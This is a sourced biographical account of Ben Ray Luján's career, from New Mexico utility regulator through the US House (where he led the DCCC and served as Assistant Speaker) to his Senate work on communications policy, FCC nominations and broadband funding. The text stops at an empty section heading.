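# Ben Ray Luján: a career from New Mexico utility regulator to the US Senate Commerce Committee

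## Family politics and the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission, to 2008

Ben Ray Luján is a Democratic US senator from New Mexico. He entered the Senate in January 2021 and won a second term in November 2026. His first elected office was a seat on the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission (PRC), the state body that regulates utilities and telephone companies, which he held from 2005 to 2008. He then served in the US House of Representatives from 2009 to 2021. He chaired the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which works to elect Democrats to the House, and then spent two years as Assistant Speaker, a party leadership post. In the Senate he has led the Democrats on the subcommittee that handles communications, first as chair and then as ranking member.

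Those two titles depend on which party controls the chamber. Congress does most of its detailed work in committees, each with its own field of law, and most committees divide that field among subcommittees. The chair, who comes from the majority party, heads the committee or subcommittee and decides which hearings to hold and which bills to take up. The ranking member is the minority party's most senior member, who leads that party's questioning and bargaining but cannot set the agenda.

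Luján grew up in Nambé, a small farming community north of Santa Fe. His father, also named Ben Luján, joined the Santa Fe County Commission after the 1970 election, entered the state House of Representatives in 1975 and was its speaker from 2001 until he died in 2012. The younger Luján dealt blackjack at a tribal casino, attended the University of New Mexico and then worked in state government. Vote Smart, which compiles politicians' records, lists him as a deputy state treasurer and as chief financial officer and director of administrative services at the Department of Cultural Affairs. It gives 2007 as the year of his business degree from New Mexico Highlands University, when he was already chairing the Public Regulation Commission.

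### The commission and the 2004 election

The PRC was a young agency with unusually broad responsibilities. In *Study of the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission*, a review for the state's League of Women Voters, Heldmeyer, Van Peski and colleagues (2013) traced it to a constitutional amendment that merged two older bodies, one with three members elected statewide and the other with three appointed by the governor. The new commission took over the work of both in January 1999, and voters in each of five districts elected one commissioner. A US citizen over 21 who had lived in New Mexico for a year could run, even without a background in law, engineering or finance.

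The commission oversaw electric and gas utilities, telecommunications, insurance and some transportation companies. It depended on the legislature for its powers and nearly all its money, and Luján's father presided over one of the legislature's two chambers throughout his son's term.

Luján won the commission's third district, which covered the northeast, north-central and central parts of the state, in November 2004. He is usually said to have chaired the commission from 2005 to 2007. The 2005 date comes from later biographies, while trade-press stories call him chairman from March 2006 onward. Insurance Journal (2008) reported in January of that year that Commissioner Jason Marks had succeeded him.

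A case before the PRC ran somewhat like a trial. The commission opened a docket when a company applied for higher rates or when the commission's staff suspected that a company was not meeting an obligation. The company, the staff, the attorney general, nonprofit groups and competing firms could take part and offer testimony. They often negotiated a settlement. The legislative analyst Earnest (2006) explained in *Fiscal Impact Report* that a settlement had to be in writing and that the commissioners could refuse it. The commissioners then voted on a final order, which had the force of law. In telephone cases the loser could appeal to the state Supreme Court, which had to uphold the order unless it was arbitrary, lacked substantial evidence or broke the law.

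### Qwest's $788 million

One such telephone case was already open when Luján arrived. In 2001, the PRC had reached an agreement with Qwest, the Denver company that ran most of New Mexico's local lines. The legislature had told the commission to stop using the traditional method of setting Qwest's prices to cover its costs plus a permitted return on investment. Under the five-year plan that replaced it, the PRC closed eight pending cases and let Qwest charge more for basic home service if it met its targets. In return, Qwest promised to meet service standards and invest $788 million in its New Mexico network by March 2006, or about $157.6 million a year, a quarter more than it had been spending.

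The spending fell from $275.2 million in the first year to $68.1 million in the second and $85.4 million in the third, according to the state Supreme Court's opinion in *Qwest Corp. v. New Mexico PRC*, by Justice Patricio Serna (2006). By then Qwest had earned two increases in its price cap and was $45 million behind schedule. Based on the rate of spending over the next two quarters, the PRC expected a final shortfall of around $220 million.

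Qwest argued that it had met 90 percent of the target to date, that it was meeting the service standards anyway, and that a telecommunications slump had made the full $788 million unnecessary. On April 14, 2005, the PRC ordered the company to invest the whole sum or give customers credits or refunds for any shortfall. Tech Monitor reported that the five-member commission voted unanimously, which means Luján supported the order three months into his term. That July, the commission also ordered Qwest to pay a $2 million fine and $1.5 million to five telecommunications companies over breaches of state and federal rules, according to Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record*.

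Qwest appealed the investment order. Its strongest argument was that no statute expressly allowed the PRC to order refunds of this kind. The court answered that the legislature had let the commission approve plans like Qwest's, which implied the power to choose incentives to enforce them. The plan itself also allowed the PRC to add incentives if the existing ones proved too weak. Qwest also argued that it should get credit for $46 million of software spending, which would have closed the third-year gap. But Qwest had asked for an accounting measure that excluded software when it negotiated the plan, and the court accepted the PRC's compromise of counting only software spending above the pre-2001 level. It upheld the order in June 2006, with one of the five justices dissenting in part.

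While the appeal was pending, Qwest offered to settle by investing $85 million, which the PRC judged too little. Some legislators evidently feared the commission would give in. A February 2006 bill would have barred the PRC from settling such an appeal unless the company complied with the original order or paid money to benefit its customers. Earnest recorded the PRC's objection that the bill could leave it unable to defend its orders vigorously or supervise settlements properly.

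The New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 992* (2007) dates the settlement to that December, after the court's ruling. Marks gave its terms in a campaign summary, Democracy for New Mexico's *Jason Marks*. Against a final shortfall of $224 million, Qwest had to invest $255 million in designated new projects and pay $22 million in bill credits, more than $30 a line. That is three times the company's earlier offer. However, Qwest gained time, since it had owed the original money by March 2006. A new three-year plan also gave it more freedom over pricing and promotions, but froze the price of basic service. Accounts of the settlement give the sums but not how each commissioner voted, so the 2005 order is firmer evidence of Luján's position.

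Baca and Pappas (2008), in *Update on Telecommunications Competition and the Qwest AFOR Settlement*, told legislators on Qwest's behalf that the company had spent $132 million by early September 2008, exceeding a $127.5 million milestone due that October. More than $61 million of that went to high-speed internet. CenturyLink, which later bought Qwest, completed the work at a cost of $258 million. According to Telecompetitor's *CenturyLink touts New Mexico network investment*, the company said its broadband reached 85 percent of residents, above its goal of 83 percent, though the average in rural areas was 75 percent.

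The PRC had no direct way to order any of this. Baca and Pappas complained of unequal treatment, noting that the commission did not regulate the prices or service quality of internet, cable or wireless companies. Between 2000 and 2007, the number of wireless customers in the state rose from about 395,000 to 1.4 million, while Qwest's lines fell from about 854,000 to 678,000. The commission got broadband built because a traditional telephone company had to make good on a broken promise, but it could not have done the same with a cable or wireless firm.

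### Renewable power and the climate agreement

The commission had much firmer authority over electricity. A renewable portfolio standard requires a utility to get a set share of the electricity it sells from renewable sources. The PRC adopted New Mexico's first one in December 2002, two years before Luján's election, which required 5 percent by 2006 and 10 percent by 2011, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *New Mexico RPS* (2010). The legislature wrote those figures into law in 2004.

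In March 2007 the New Mexico Legislature doubled the renewable power goal. Its *SCORC/SB 418* required investor-owned utilities to reach 15 percent by 2015 and 20 percent by 2020. Customer-owned rural electric cooperatives got an easier schedule that ended at 10 percent. To limit costs, the law excused utilities from buying renewable power above a price threshold set by the PRC and capped what the standard could add to the largest customers' bills.

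The same law required utilities to diversify their renewable sources but set no proportions. The PRC set them in a rule it passed three to two. FMLink's *New Mexico sets new goals for specific renewable sources* (2007) called the extra requirements an unusual step. From 2011, at least 20 percent of a utility's renewable supply had to be solar, at least 20 percent wind, and at least 10 percent biomass or geothermal. Another 1.5 percent, rising to 3 percent in 2015, had to come from distributed generation, meaning small generators near the customers who use the power, such as rooftop panels.

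For a utility that sells 1,000 units of electricity a year, the law and the rule together worked out like this:

| Year | Renewable units required | Solar | Wind | Biomass or geothermal | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 50 | no minimum | no minimum | no minimum | no minimum |
| 2011 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 2015 | 150 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 6 |

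The utility could fill roughly the other half of its renewable quota with whichever eligible source was cheapest. Without the rule, it could have relied much more heavily on that one source, subject only to the law's general instruction to diversify. North American Windpower's *NM Public Regulation Commission Sets RE Diversification Rules* noted that the rule let utilities miss the targets if meeting them would raise the cost of electricity by more than 2 percent or make the system less reliable. Cooperatives were exempt from the required mix.

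It is hard to determine how much of this was Luján's doing. His Senate office says that he worked with his colleagues to develop a portfolio standard, which is fair but incomplete. The legislature set the 20 percent figure, and the commission added the required mix during his term. He was chairman when the mix passed 3–2, but press reports do not name the three commissioners who voted for it. Marks claimed in his campaign summary to have sponsored the rule. A later commission, also voting 3–2, kept the required mix but let each unit of solar power count double toward the standard. Utility Dive reported environmentalists' complaint that this would reduce the amount of renewable power utilities had to add.

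On December 1, 2006, a few months before the 2007 law, utility regulators met in San Francisco to sign a Joint Action Framework on Climate Change. Mara (2006) reported that the heads of the California, Oregon, Washington and New Mexico commissions all signed, which would make Luján the New Mexico signatory, although the story does not name him. But the copy in the California Public Utilities Commission's *West Coast Public Utility Commissions' Joint Action Framework on Climate Change* has signature lines for only the three coastal states. It also contains a promise of outreach to neighboring states, so New Mexico probably joined a document that the other three had drafted.

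Under the framework, the commissions agreed to compare their best methods for saving energy, explore emissions standards for new long-term power supplies, look for ways to remove barriers to carbon capture, and have their staffs write a yearly work plan, but they did not commit to any numerical targets. Marks's list of PRC achievements from 2005 to 2007 includes a more concrete measure, a rule that made utilities assume a standard price for carbon dioxide emissions in their long-range planning. This raises the estimated cost of a coal plant before anyone decides to build it. New Mexico had left the regional agreement by August 2019, when Nevada joined, according to the Las Vegas Sun (2019).

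### The insurance superintendent

The worst publicity of Luján's chairmanship came from the PRC's Insurance Division. Insurance companies had to deposit securities with the state to guarantee that they could pay claims, and Century Bank held about $400 million of these securities. In 2005 the insurance superintendent, Eric Serna, approved a contract change that raised the bank's maximum fee from 0.2 to 0.25 percent, above the legal cap. The bank had meanwhile given more than $124,000 to a health foundation that Serna had founded and whose board he led. He said the fee was a mistake and the donations were proper.

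The commission's first response came quickly, in March 2006, when the four commissioners present voted unanimously to restore the lower fee, make the bank refund overpayments of up to $200,000 and refer the matter to the attorney general, according to Insurance Journal's *New Mexico Superintendent Serna To Resign from Nonprofit Board* (2006). Eric Serna agreed to leave the foundation's board after meeting with Luján and Marks, and went on paid leave in April.

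The inquiry then became political. Attorney General Patricia Madrid, a Democrat, was running for Congress, and a group of Republican lawmakers said she had conflicts of interest, including having helped set up the foundation. Commissioner David King, a Republican, wanted an independent investigator. Luján said he had "every faith" that Madrid would act swiftly and ethically, Insurance Journal (2006) reported.

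Eric Serna retired in June, before the investigation was over, under an agreement in which he promised not to sue the PRC. Marks said that Luján had largely negotiated it, according to Insurance Journal's *New Mexico superintendent announces retirement, under investigation* (2006). Commissioner E. Shirley Baca cast the only vote against. She had no objection to the retirement, but she said that attaching conditions amounted to "holding us hostage", and she disliked letting him keep his title for another month. Marks's defense was that firing him could have meant a long and expensive court fight. (His later campaign summary listed the superintendent's removal among his own achievements and did not mention Luján, a reason for some caution about its other claims of credit.)

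The PRC's search for a successor drew a complaint about secrecy. After a closed meeting in September 2006, the commission authorized its chief of staff to negotiate with a finalist it would not name. According to Insurance Journal (2006), the head of the New Mexico Foundation for Open Government said the commission appeared to be breaking the law. The commission's lawyer replied that state law allowed private discussion of personnel matters, and that approaching a candidate was different from appointing one.

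Luján also later presented some of his insurance work as an accomplishment. *About Ben*, published by his House office, describes a PRC investigation into how health insurers denied claims and voided policies, and says it led to legislation that closed loopholes. His Senate office also lists an effort to direct all distributions from the state's Fire Fund to fire services. Both accounts come from his own offices and give no votes or dates.

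Heldmeyer and colleagues thought the PRC's problems went beyond any one commissioner. Their list, which covers the whole period since 1999, included headlines about commissioners' personal problems, an employee who went to prison for extorting payments from a regulated company, and a state Supreme Court that usually overturned the commission's decisions on appeal, though not the Qwest order. They blamed much of the trouble on a selection method that did not test for expertise. In 2013, New Mexico began requiring new candidates to have ten years of relevant experience, or of experience and education combined, and moved insurance to a separate agency. Luján, who came to the commission from state finance jobs and without a degree, would probably have struggled to meet the experience requirement in 2004.

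He gave up the chair in January 2008, while running for the congressional seat that Tom Udall was leaving, and stayed on the commission until the end of that year.

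## The US House, 2009 to 2021: committees, campaign chair and Assistant Speaker

Udall gave up New Mexico's third congressional district in 2008 to run for the Senate, and six Democrats entered the primary to replace him. Luján won it on June 3 with just under 42 percent of the vote, ahead of the developer Don Wiviott, who came second with 25 percent. The primary was harder than any of Luján's general elections for the seat, none of which was close.

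| Election | Luján | Republican opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 57% | Dan East, 30% |
| 2010 | 57% | Thomas Mullins, 43% |
| 2012 | 63% | Jefferson Byrd, 37% |
| 2014 | 62% | Jefferson Byrd, 38% |
| 2016 | 62% | Michael Romero, 38% |
| 2018 | 63% | Jerald McFall, 31% |

That makes six terms. An Associated Press item of November 2026 gives five, which is wrong.

### Committee posts

Luján started on the Science and Technology Committee. According to Democracy for New Mexico's *Rep. Luján named vice chair of technology and innovation subcommittee* (2009), by February 2009 he was vice chair of its technology subcommittee, which oversaw the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. He joined the Natural Resources Committee in May 2010 and kept his science seat. He later became the top Democrat on the Natural Resources subcommittee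 for Indian and Alaska Native affairs, which suited a district with 15 pueblos, the Jicarilla Apache and part of the Navajo Nation. Vote Smart also lists service on the Homeland Security Committee.

At the end of 2012, Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi announced that the party's steering committee had recommended Luján for the Energy and Commerce Committee from January 2013 (Pelosi's office, *Pelosi, Steering Committee Announce Key Committee Recommendations*, 2012). Energy and Commerce handles telecommunications, consumer protection, energy and much of health policy. It also oversees the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephone service and use of the airwaves, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices.

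Luján took seats on two of its subcommittees, Communications and Technology, and Oversight and Investigations. Members could question regulators and executives at hearings and in writing afterwards, propose amendments to bills, and vote on whether to send those bills to the full House. He had held a different kind of power at the PRC, where three votes were enough to order a telephone company to spend money. Democrats were in the minority from 2011 to 2019, so Republicans set the committee's agenda for his first six years on it.

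He rejoined the communications subcommittee in 2019, having left it earlier. In the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Luján Announces His Energy & Commerce Subcommittee Assignments For 116th Congress*, he named consumer privacy and broadband infrastructure among the committee's coming work. Rural broadband was one of his stated priorities in these years, but he did more concrete work on it in the Senate.

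### National laboratories and online piracy

Los Alamos National Laboratory lay in Luján's district, and he took an interest in how its inventions reach the market. A laboratory may use public money to develop a sensor or a material that it cannot manufacture. Technology transfer gets such inventions to companies, often by licensing a patent. Luján helped create the Technology Transfer Caucus and served as a co-chair, according to HuffPost. A caucus is an informal group of members with a shared interest. It can build support for a bill but cannot approve one, so his role in founding it is better evidence of his priorities than of his achievements. His seat on the Oversight and Investigations subcommittee gave him a more formal way to pursue the issue. Los Alamos Daily Post's *Luján Named to Energy and Commerce Subcommittees* quoted him on the chance it offered to oversee the Department of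 Energy and its laboratories.

Luján abandoned his first prominent position on internet law, which concerned the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA). The bill, which Republican Lamar Smith introduced in October 2011, would have let the attorney general seek court orders against foreign websites that committed or facilitated piracy aimed at Americans. The orders could also have applied to companies not accused of piracy, requiring internet providers to block a site, search engines to stop linking to it, and payment and advertising companies to stop doing business with it. Film and music companies wanted these measures because they could not easily sue a site's foreign owner. Opponents feared that the bill would block lawful material along with pirated material and damage the system that directs people to websites.

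Luján was one of 31 cosponsors of the Stop Online Piracy Act, 16 of them Democrats, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3261*. Campaign money does little to explain his support. ProPublica's *SOPA Opera* lists $26,725 in contributions to him from the television, film and music industries across the 2008 and 2010 elections, and $25,200 from computer and internet companies, which mostly opposed the bill.

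The bill reached a committee drafting session in December 2011. After large online protests, its sponsors shelved it on January 20, 2012. Luján withdrew his name the following Monday. He said he had talked to people in the district over the weekend, taken "another hard look at the bill", and could no longer support it "in its current form", according to the Benton Institute's *House Democrat pulls support for SOPA*. He still thought Congress should act against piracy. The timing is a reason to give him little credit, since the bill had already been shelved and he risked little by withdrawing.

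### Questioning Mark Zuckerberg

On April 11, 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before the Energy and Commerce Committee. The immediate cause was that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through an app that only about 300,000 people had agreed to use. Luján spent much of his four minutes on people who did not use Facebook, a group he said the hearing had barely discussed.

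He began with scraping, the automated copying of information from many web pages. Facebook had just admitted that outsiders could have used one of its search features to scrape data on virtually all of its 2 billion users. Luján said a technology executive had demonstrated the problem in 2013 and a security researcher had raised it again in 2015, yet Facebook had turned the feature off only the week before. Zuckerberg said he was not specifically familiar with the earlier warnings and that the feature showed only public information. Luján asked why the company had taken so long, but moved on without waiting for an answer.

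Luján asked Mark Zuckerberg whether Facebook had detailed profiles of people who had never signed up. Zuckerberg replied that it collected data from such people "for security purposes", to prevent scraping. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Facebook Collects Internet Data on Non-Users* (2018) noted that journalists had reported this practice before, but the company had not explicitly described it in public. Luján called the results "shadow profiles", a term Zuckerberg said he did not know.

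Zuckerberg had more trouble with Luján's questions about how much data Facebook held. Luján cited a report that Facebook had as many as 29,000 data points on an average user, compared with an average of 1,500 for other platforms. Zuckerberg could not confirm that figure, did not know the figure for non-users, and offered to have his team follow up. *Facebook CEO didn't have all the answers for Congress* (Ortutay and Liedtke, 2018) included the exchange in its account of what he could not explain.

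Luján then asked whether a person without an account could opt out. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, Zuckerberg replied that anyone could opt out of data collection for advertising, but that Facebook needed to know when someone was repeatedly trying to access its services. This reason has some merit, because a scraper does not need an account and Facebook could miss one if it watched only its own users. But it does not answer Luján's objection about consent. Zuckerberg had been telling Congress that people controlled their data, and someone who had never joined Facebook had never agreed to its terms. Luján added that Facebook's page for non-users who wanted their data sent them to Facebook account settings, even though they had no account.

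Two weeks later the committee's Democrats sent Facebook hundreds of written questions and complained that they had received no replies on the points Zuckerberg had left open. *E&C Democrats Send Follow-up Questions to Zuckerberg* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2018) listed Luján's question about non-users among these points.

Facebook addressed the subject in June, in its answers to two Senate committees. Thubron reported in *Facebook releases over 450 pages of answers to Senators' questions* that the company denied creating profiles of people without accounts and said it did not use their browsing records to target ads at them. KitGuru also quoted the company as saying that when a non-user visited a website containing Facebook's tools, it had no information identifying that person. These answers narrowed Zuckerberg's concession to Luján but did not retract it. A company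 can collect data from a non-user by logging visits from an unnamed browser, without assembling what it would call a profile.

Facebook's reply to the House committee ran to 748 pages. More than half of it consisted of ten passages pasted in repeatedly, according to IT Pro's *Facebook's 750-page response to Congress repeats itself 437 times*, and in 42 places the company dismissed a question as not germane. The committee caused some of the repetition, as one member, Anna Eshoo, had passed on more than 500 questions and comments from constituents, including one asking how Zuckerberg could look at himself in the mirror. But the reply did disclose new details of data-sharing partnerships with 52 companies.

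Luján had used his last seconds of questioning to ask whether Facebook had disclosed everything it knew about Russian interference on its platform. Zuckerberg said the company was working with "the right authorities". Luján had reason to ask because Russian hackers had broken into the campaign committee he ran.

### Running the House campaign

Luján spent two years as a chief deputy whip, helping party leaders count and win votes, and then chaired the DCCC, the House Democrats' campaign committee, from 2015 to 2019. The DCCC recruits candidates, raises money, and decides which districts get staff and advertising. Much of the skill is in choosing those districts, because money spent on a hopeless race can't go to a close one.

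In 2016 Democrats gained six seats, which left them with 194 of 435, 24 short of a majority. House Democrats nevertheless re-elected Luján as campaign chair unanimously, according to DCCC's *Congressman Ben Ray Luján Becomes the Highest-Ranking Latino in the House*. In 2018 they gained about 40 seats and won control with 235. His colleagues gave him much of the credit, but it is hard to say how many of these gains his committee produced, because the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm election and Donald Trump was unpopular.

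The DCCC's involvement in primaries was more divisive. In February 2018, before the Democratic primary for a Republican-held seat in Houston, it published damaging research about Laura Moser, a progressive candidate. The research highlighted an old magazine article in which she had written scornfully about living in Paris, Texas. The committee argued that Democrats would lose a winnable seat in November because of the article. Moser's supporters replied that local voters, not Washington, should make that judgment. The attack brought her new attention and donations, and she reached the runoff. The Houston Chronicle reported that Luján stood by the decision. Moser lost the runoff to Lizzie Fletcher, who won the seat in November. Fletcher's victory is consistent with the committee's argument but does not show that Moser would have lost.

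The DCCC had a better case for intervening in primaries in California, where candidates of all parties compete in a single primary and the top two advance. If six Democrats each got 9 percent of the vote and two Republicans each got 23 percent, no Democrat would be on the November ballot, even though Democrats had won 54 percent of the primary vote. The DCCC backed candidates in some crowded districts to prevent this. Houston didn't have this risk because the runoff guaranteed a Democratic nominee.

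### The hack and the failed pact

Russian military intelligence officers entered the DCCC's network in April 2016 with an employee's stolen login and published internal documents under the name Guccifer 2.0. They included the committee's assessments of its own candidates, which were useful to the candidates' opponents. The Congressional Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, used the documents in an advertisement against Joe Garcia in Florida, according to Roll Call's *Mueller report is a reminder that Russian hack hit House races, too*. BuzzFeed News' *Democrats’ Top Super PAC Pledges Not To Use Hacked Material* reported such advertisements in at least two House races.

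In 2017 Luján wrote to Steve Stivers, chair of the National Republican Congressional Committee, the DCCC's Republican counterpart. He asked for a promise not to use material from Russian hacking and for a joint plan with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Election Law Blog. The two men and their executive directors met privately in early June 2018. Luján and Stivers also argued publicly that month about hacked material. Luján wanted campaigns never to use it, while Stivers said candidates could not pretend it didn't exist once it was public, according to The Daily Beast's *House Republican and Democratic campaign leaders try to broker truce*.

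Stivers's point was a problem for any agreement. If newspapers report on a stolen memo, a candidate who quotes the coverage is using stolen material, but a ban on mentioning the story would force candidates to ignore something voters already know. An NRCC official told Defense One (2018) that the two sides had come close to agreeing and that press coverage was a major obstacle.

The talks collapsed in September, two months before the election, when the Republicans withdrew. Two days earlier, Luján had told The Wall Street Journal that he hoped to announce terms that week. The Republicans said Democrats had broken a promise not to discuss the negotiations with the press, and Democrats said the Republicans had been looking for an excuse. Stivers insisted that his committee did not intend to use stolen material, according to The Hill's *NRCC chief faults Dems for breakdown in talks over hacked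 information*. A week later, Luján answered that Stivers had been the first to reveal the talks, in June. Both complaints about disclosure could be true, and neither concerned the terms of the pact.

Luján signed a pledge for the DCCC alone. In the text it published, the DCCC promised never to seek out stolen information, never to use material it knew to be stolen or promote it to the press, and to report approaches by foreign actors to law enforcement. The pledge had no enforcement mechanism. Even a joint version would have had a large gap, because it was meant to cover only the two party committees and their candidates, not groups like the one behind the Garcia advertisement.

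The Republicans had been hacked too. In April 2018 a contractor discovered that an intruder had been monitoring the email accounts of four senior NRCC aides for several months, according to Political Wire's *Emails of NRCC officials stolen in major 2018 hack* (2018). The NRCC knew this before its chairman, Stivers, met with Luján, but the public did not learn of it until December. Despite the hack, Luján and Stivers never resumed their talks on a pact. Roll Call's *DCCC again asks NRCC to pledge not to use hacked materials* (2019) reported that Luján's successor, Cheri Bustos, was still asking for the same promise in October 2019.

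### Assistant Speaker

House Democrats rewarded Luján for the 2018 victory by electing him assistant Democratic leader, the fourth-ranking post in their leadership, on November 28. Bustos and David Cicilline had both been running but dropped out when he entered the race, leaving him unopposed. Roll Call's *Rep. Ben Ray Luján Elected Assistant Democratic Leader* (2018) reported that both said he deserved the post for his work on the election.

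The post's title changed before Luján took office. James Clyburn had held it as assistant Democratic leader while the party was in the minority and Pelosi was its leader. When Democrats took control in January 2019, Pelosi became Speaker and Luján became Assistant Speaker. This was a party job that gave him no power to take over if the Speaker was absent. Luján described it as gathering ideas from across the Democratic membership to build an agenda, protecting the majority and holding the Trump administration to account, according to NM Political Report's *Lujan elected to House leadership post* (2018). In practice, he helped settle and explain the party's priorities. He kept his Energy and Commerce seat.

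The post is also why his office and *Ben R. Luján*, a page from BOLD PAC, the Congressional Hispanic Caucus's campaign arm, called him the "highest-ranking Hispanic in Congress". The label refers to his leadership position, not to seniority. Four Hispanic senators were serving at the time, but none held as high a leadership position in either party. After the 2016 election, the DCCC had made a narrower claim, calling him the highest-ranking Latino in the House because he chaired the committee. That was more debatable, since Linda Sánchez was then vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Hispanic Americans in Party Leadership Positions* lists her for those two years but not Luján.

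Luján announced his Senate campaign on April 1, 2019, three months after becoming Assistant Speaker, and held that post until he left the House in January 2021.

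## The Senate from 2021: communications policy on the Commerce Committee

Udall announced in March 2019 that he would retire, opening a seat that Luján had wanted once before. Maggie Toulouse Oliver, New Mexico's secretary of state, dropped out of the Democratic primary that October, leaving Luján unopposed. In November 2020 he beat Republican Mark Ronchetti, a television weather forecaster, by 51.7 to 45.6 percent, or 56,000 votes. Joe Biden won the state by almost 11 points on the same day, a much larger margin than Luján's.

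He has sat on five committees throughout his time in the Senate, with one change.

| Congress | Committees | Post on the communications subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–23) | Commerce, Health, Agriculture, Indian Affairs, Budget | Chair |
| 118th (2023–25) | Commerce, Health, Agriculture, Indian Affairs, Budget | Chair |
| 119th (2025–27) | Commerce, Finance, Agriculture, Indian Affairs, Budget | Ranking member |

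The Finance Committee writes legislation on taxes, Medicare and Medicaid, so Luján still worked on health policy after he left the health committee. Legisletter's *Senator Ben Ray Luján, Democratic from New Mexico* also lists him as ranking member of an agriculture subcommittee on nutrition and a member of the Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, technology and data privacy.

### From chair to ranking member

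Luján became chair of the Communications subcommittee in February 2021, a month after joining the Senate. Eggerton's *Sen. Ben Ray Luján Named Communications Subcommittee Chair* attributes the news to CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, which congratulated him. The subcommittee covers telephones, the internet, television, radio, satellites and emergency communications. It oversees the FCC and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, advises the president on telecommunications, manages the federal government's own use of the airwaves and runs broadband grants.

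The full Commerce Committee votes on bills and nominations, so the subcommittee chairmanship mainly let Luján choose hearings. In *Luján Retains Key Committee, Subcommittee Leadership Positions for 118th Congress*, his office counted seven hearings in his first two years, on subjects including spectrum, telehealth, vaccine information and "AI algorithms".

Republicans won the Senate in 2024, and Deb Fischer of Nebraska took over the subcommittee in 2025. Luján, now the ranking member, no longer chose its hearings, and Democrats no longer had the votes to confirm or block nominees on their own. Senator Ben Ray Luján's office (2025) claimed that six of the 47 bills he introduced became law that year. Congressional offices usually count bills that Congress folded into larger packages. The minority mostly lost on communications policy. In July 2025, for example, Republicans canceled about $1.1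 billion for public broadcasting, which the subcommittee also oversees, over Democratic opposition.

### FCC nominations and the 2022 absence

The FCC has five seats, and by law one party can hold at most three. From January 2021 it had two Democrats and two Republicans, so the Democrats could not pass anything that both Republicans opposed, such as rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Luján spent months urging Biden to fill the vacancy, according to his office's *Luján Statement on Nomination of Jessica Rosenworcel*. In October 2021 Biden nominated Rosenworcel as permanent FCC chair, Gigi Sohn for the empty seat and Alan Davidson to run NTIA.

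The Senate confirmed Rosenworcel in December and Davidson in January, both with Republican votes. Republicans did not support Sohn, a longtime consumer advocate. They objected to her tweets attacking Fox News and to her role on the board of Locast, a nonprofit that had streamed broadcasters' signals without permission and lost in court. Her supporters replied that she had defended the right of conservative channels to be carried, and executives at Newsmax and One America News backed her.

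Luján had a stroke on January 27, 2022. The Senate was split 50–50, with the vice president breaking ties, so without him the Democrats had 49 votes and could not win a party-line vote. The Senate still passed bills with bipartisan support. The Commerce Committee was also split, 14–14, and its chair, Maria Cantwell, postponed a vote on Sohn's nomination planned for February 2. In the meantime, she held a second hearing, on the Locast case. Luján returned on March 3, and the committee tied on the nomination that day, so Democratic leaders would need an extra vote of the full Senate to bring it to the floor.

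Several Democrats would not commit to Sohn, and she withdrew in March 2023, on the day Joe Manchin of West Virginia announced his opposition. Luján's absence had delayed her nomination by about a month, but it lasted more than sixteen months in all. Anna Gomez, a less contentious choice, won confirmation that September and finally gave the Democrats a majority on the FCC. The commission restored the equal-treatment rules in April 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down the following January.

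Two commissioners left the FCC in June 2025, under Donald Trump, and it soon had only three members: its Republican chair, Brendan Carr, fellow Republican Olivia Trusty, and Gomez. Democrats had wanted the Senate to confirm Trusty alongside a Democrat, but it confirmed her alone. Luján made the same demand about later nominees. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026), he said in June 2026 that Trump should fill the empty seats but "also nominate Democrats and renominate Anna Gomez", whose term was ending.

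This demand rests on custom, since the law limits how many seats one party can hold but does not guarantee the other party any. On November 18, Republicans on the committee advanced another of Trump's nominees, Danielle Thumann Severs, without a Democratic counterpart. Keith (2026) reported in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Thumann FCC Nomination With Democrats Absent* that the Democrats stayed away. Unless the full Senate confirms Severs before the new Congress opens in January 2027, Trump would have to resubmit the nomination to a Democratic Senate.

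### Money to build networks

The infrastructure law of November 2021 provided $65 billion for broadband. Most of it, $42.45 billion, went to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), through which NTIA pays states to extend internet connections. Luján's office says he pushed in the negotiations for more money for states where broadband costs more to build. The law favored those states by allocating a tenth of the program's money according to how many unserved homes and businesses each state had in high-cost areas. It also gave each state a minimum of $100 million and divided the rest according to each state's total number of unserved locations.

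In June 2023, NTIA announced an allocation of $675 million for New Mexico, about $320 per resident compared with a national average of around $127. Many other senators from rural states wanted a formula like this, so the size of the award is weak evidence of Luján's personal influence.

Luján's oversight of the program was friendly while Davidson ran it. At a hearing on NTIA, he argued that some places needed fiber, others needed wireless service suited to difficult terrain, and others mainly needed lower prices. "No single solution is going to work for all Americans", he said, according to *Luján Chairs Hearing on Oversight of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, from his office. NTIA's rules nevertheless strongly favored fiber, which is fast and lasts for decades but is expensive to lay to a remote ranch.

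Republicans said the fiber preference, along with conditions on labor, climate and pricing, would waste money and time. They were right that the program was slow. Each state had to write a five-year plan, get NTIA's approval for a two-part proposal, let companies and local governments dispute the map of unserved addresses, hold a competition among providers and then send the results to NTIA. When Biden left office, more than three years after the law passed, BEAD had not connected any homes.

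In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped the fiber preference and many of the conditions, and told states to run a new round of bidding that favored the cheapest offers, including satellite service. Democrats objected that this would delay construction again and leave some rural customers with worse connections. Luján had himself argued for a mix of technologies, so he had a stronger case against the delay than against ending the fiber preference. The new round cut planned spending to roughly half the national total. The administration later tried to use the leftover money to pressure states over their AI laws.

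### Money to pay the bill

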